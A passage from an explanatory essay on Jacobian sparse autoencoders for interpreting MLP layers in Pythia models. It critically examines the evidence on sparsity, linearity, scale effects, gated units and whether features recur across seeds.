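The latents were about as interpretable as those of standard SAEs. Farnik and colleagues had one language model write an explanation of each latent from examples, and another use the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens would activate the latent. The similar scores suggest that the penalty does little harm, but they don't suggest that it helps. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs also scored nearly as well as normally trained ones, so we can't conclude from these scores that either kind of SAE has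 found the right directions.

### Does a connection mean the same thing everywhere?

The latents don't need to be matched across inputs, because latent 500 has the same dictionary direction on every token. The strength of its connection to an output latent can still vary, since the gates φ′(z) depend on the token. To count as a global feature, the connection should have a similar strength whenever both latents are active.

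Some pairs of input and output latents look promising. In layer 15 of Pythia 410M, Farnik and colleagues examined a pair with one of the strongest connections. Both latents seem to respond to the part of a negative contraction before the apostrophe, such as "didn", "couldn" or "doesn". The pair's Jacobian entry was between 0.389 and 0.399 in the 12 examples where it was largest, but these examples don't show how much it varies elsewhere. This is also a simple case, because the layer seems to pass on something that its input already contains.

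In the same layer, the median across all pairs was about 0.0007 for the average absolute entry and about 0.0002 for the standard deviation of the absolute entries. This suggests that connections vary moderately from token to token, but the median pair was active together on only six tokens in the sample, too few to measure its variation well.

Farnik and colleagues warn that interpreting the pairs is subtle. In a small sample from Pythia 70M, the size of a Jacobian entry correlated only weakly (around 0.1) with the activations of the two latents it connects. A strongly active feature therefore needn't strongly affect the other features active with it, and the texts that activate a latent most may not be enough to show what its connections do.

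### Comparing trained and re-initialised models

The re-initialised control gives Jacobian SAEs an advantage over several other methods. Farnik and colleagues trained standard and Jacobian SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with newly randomised weights. The Jacobians of the trained models had fewer entries above the thresholds, even with standard SAEs, and the Jacobian penalty brought a much larger relative improvement in the trained models. Training therefore seems to make the connections between features sparser. The structure of fixed weights and changing gates, which the trained and randomised models share, would not explain this on its own.

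Smaller outputs alone could make a network look sparser by this measure. If training only made an MLP's output ten times smaller and left the dictionary directions unchanged, every Jacobian entry would also become ten times smaller and more of them would fall below 0.01, even though the pattern of connections was the same. The check with several norms addresses this problem for the penalty, but not for the comparison between trained and randomised models.

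Dividing each Jacobian by its overall norm would remove the effect of a uniform change in scale, but not the effect of stretching the activations along one feature, which enlarges only that feature's row or column. The size of an entry depends on the units of both features, so a threshold of 0.01 may be stricter for some pairs of features than for others. A better comparison would multiply each entry by the typical variation in the input latent and divide it by the typical variation in the output latent.

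### From small changes to larger ones

A Jacobian entry describes the effect of a very small change, so a connection that looks negligible could still matter when a latent changes by more. To test this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from active input latents, whose median value was 2.5, and measured the change in active output latents. Across 10 million input-output pairs in layer 15 of Pythia 410M, the absolute Jacobian entry nearly equalled the absolute change in 97.7% of cases.

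They also varied single input latents over a wider range and plotted the response. Of 10,000 sampled curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were flat at zero up to a threshold and then jumped to a sloping line, a shape called JumpReLU. The remaining 2% had other shapes, most of them close to straight.

The 97.7% is less impressive than it sounds because most entries are close to zero, and so is the change for most of those pairs, which makes agreement easy. The errors are also concentrated where they do the most harm. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from Pythia 70M, 2.1% had an entry near zero but a large change in the output latent. Farnik and colleagues found that the input latent in these cases was usually close to the threshold of a JumpReLU curve, so subtracting 1 pushed it onto the flat part and the output latent became zero. With 1,024 active pairs per token, that is about 21 missed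 connections, which could be a lot if only a few dozen connections are strong.

Subtracting 1 is also a fairly small change for the layer. If 32 active latents all had the value 2.5 and their decoder directions were perpendicular, the sum of their contributions would have a length of about 14. Changing one latent by 1 would then move the MLP's input by only 7% of that length, and most gates would barely change.

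The Jacobian could still vary between tokens even if every curve were perfectly straight. For example, the function f(s₁, s₂) = s₁s₂ is a straight line in each latent when the other is fixed, but its derivative with respect to s₁ is s₂, so the strength of the connection from s₁ depends entirely on s₂. Farnik and colleagues changed one latent at a time, which can't detect such interactions. Testing whether a connection keeps its strength across inputs would require comparing it between tokens or changing several latents together.

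The share of straight lines was noticeably higher with Jacobian SAEs than with standard ones, so the training produces some of the linearity. This makes the Jacobian a better guide to the effects of changing a latent. It could also mean that the dictionary favours directions along which the MLP does little nonlinear computation, which is its main purpose in a transformer. If so, the features with the cleanest connections may not explain most of what the layer does.

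### Beyond one MLP

A single pair of SAEs covers one MLP layer, so it doesn't show how attention moves information between tokens or how features combine over several layers. One could place SAEs throughout a model and train them together, but each dictionary would then have to give sparse connections to both the layer before it and the one after. The forum reader's test was meant to check, for rotations, whether one dictionary can do both.

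The implementation also expects MLPs like those in GPT-2, while most recent language models use gated linear units. Farnik and colleagues think the extension would be fairly easy, and the derivative is indeed simple to write down. A gated unit multiplies φ(p·x) by q·x, where p and q are two weight vectors. Its derivative with respect to x is

φ′(p·x)(q·x) p + φ(p·x) q.

Each unit therefore still contributes a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian, but its input direction is a mixture of p and q that changes with the input. In a GPT-2-style layer, only the strength of a unit's contribution changes. The Jacobians of gated layers may therefore be harder to make sparse with a fixed dictionary, even if computing them takes little more computation.

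Two later papers build on these calculations. *SCALAR* (2025) uses the same formula for an MLP in a benchmark of how sparse the interactions between SAEs are in toy language models. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) computes the Jacobian across a whole transformer block, including attention, at one token position. It holds fixed the keys and values from all earlier positions, which are the vectors attention uses to draw on earlier tokens. The result therefore describes how features at one position affect later features at the same position, but not how a feature at an earlier token affects them. The paper checks its Jacobians against the measured effect of changing the input by one part in a million, in double precision.

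Different random seeds may also give different dictionaries, and a connection can recur only if the features at both ends do. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, 30% of standard SAE features had a close counterpart in a second run. If the two ends of a connection recurred independently at that rate, both would recur for only 9% of connections. Gerasimov and colleagues found a rate of 75% on GPT-2, which would raise this to 56%. The Jacobian penalty might raise these rates because it rules out some dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, but it might lower them if many different dictionaries can make the Jacobian sparse. Training several pairs of dictionaries from different seeds and comparing their strongest connections would show which effect is larger.
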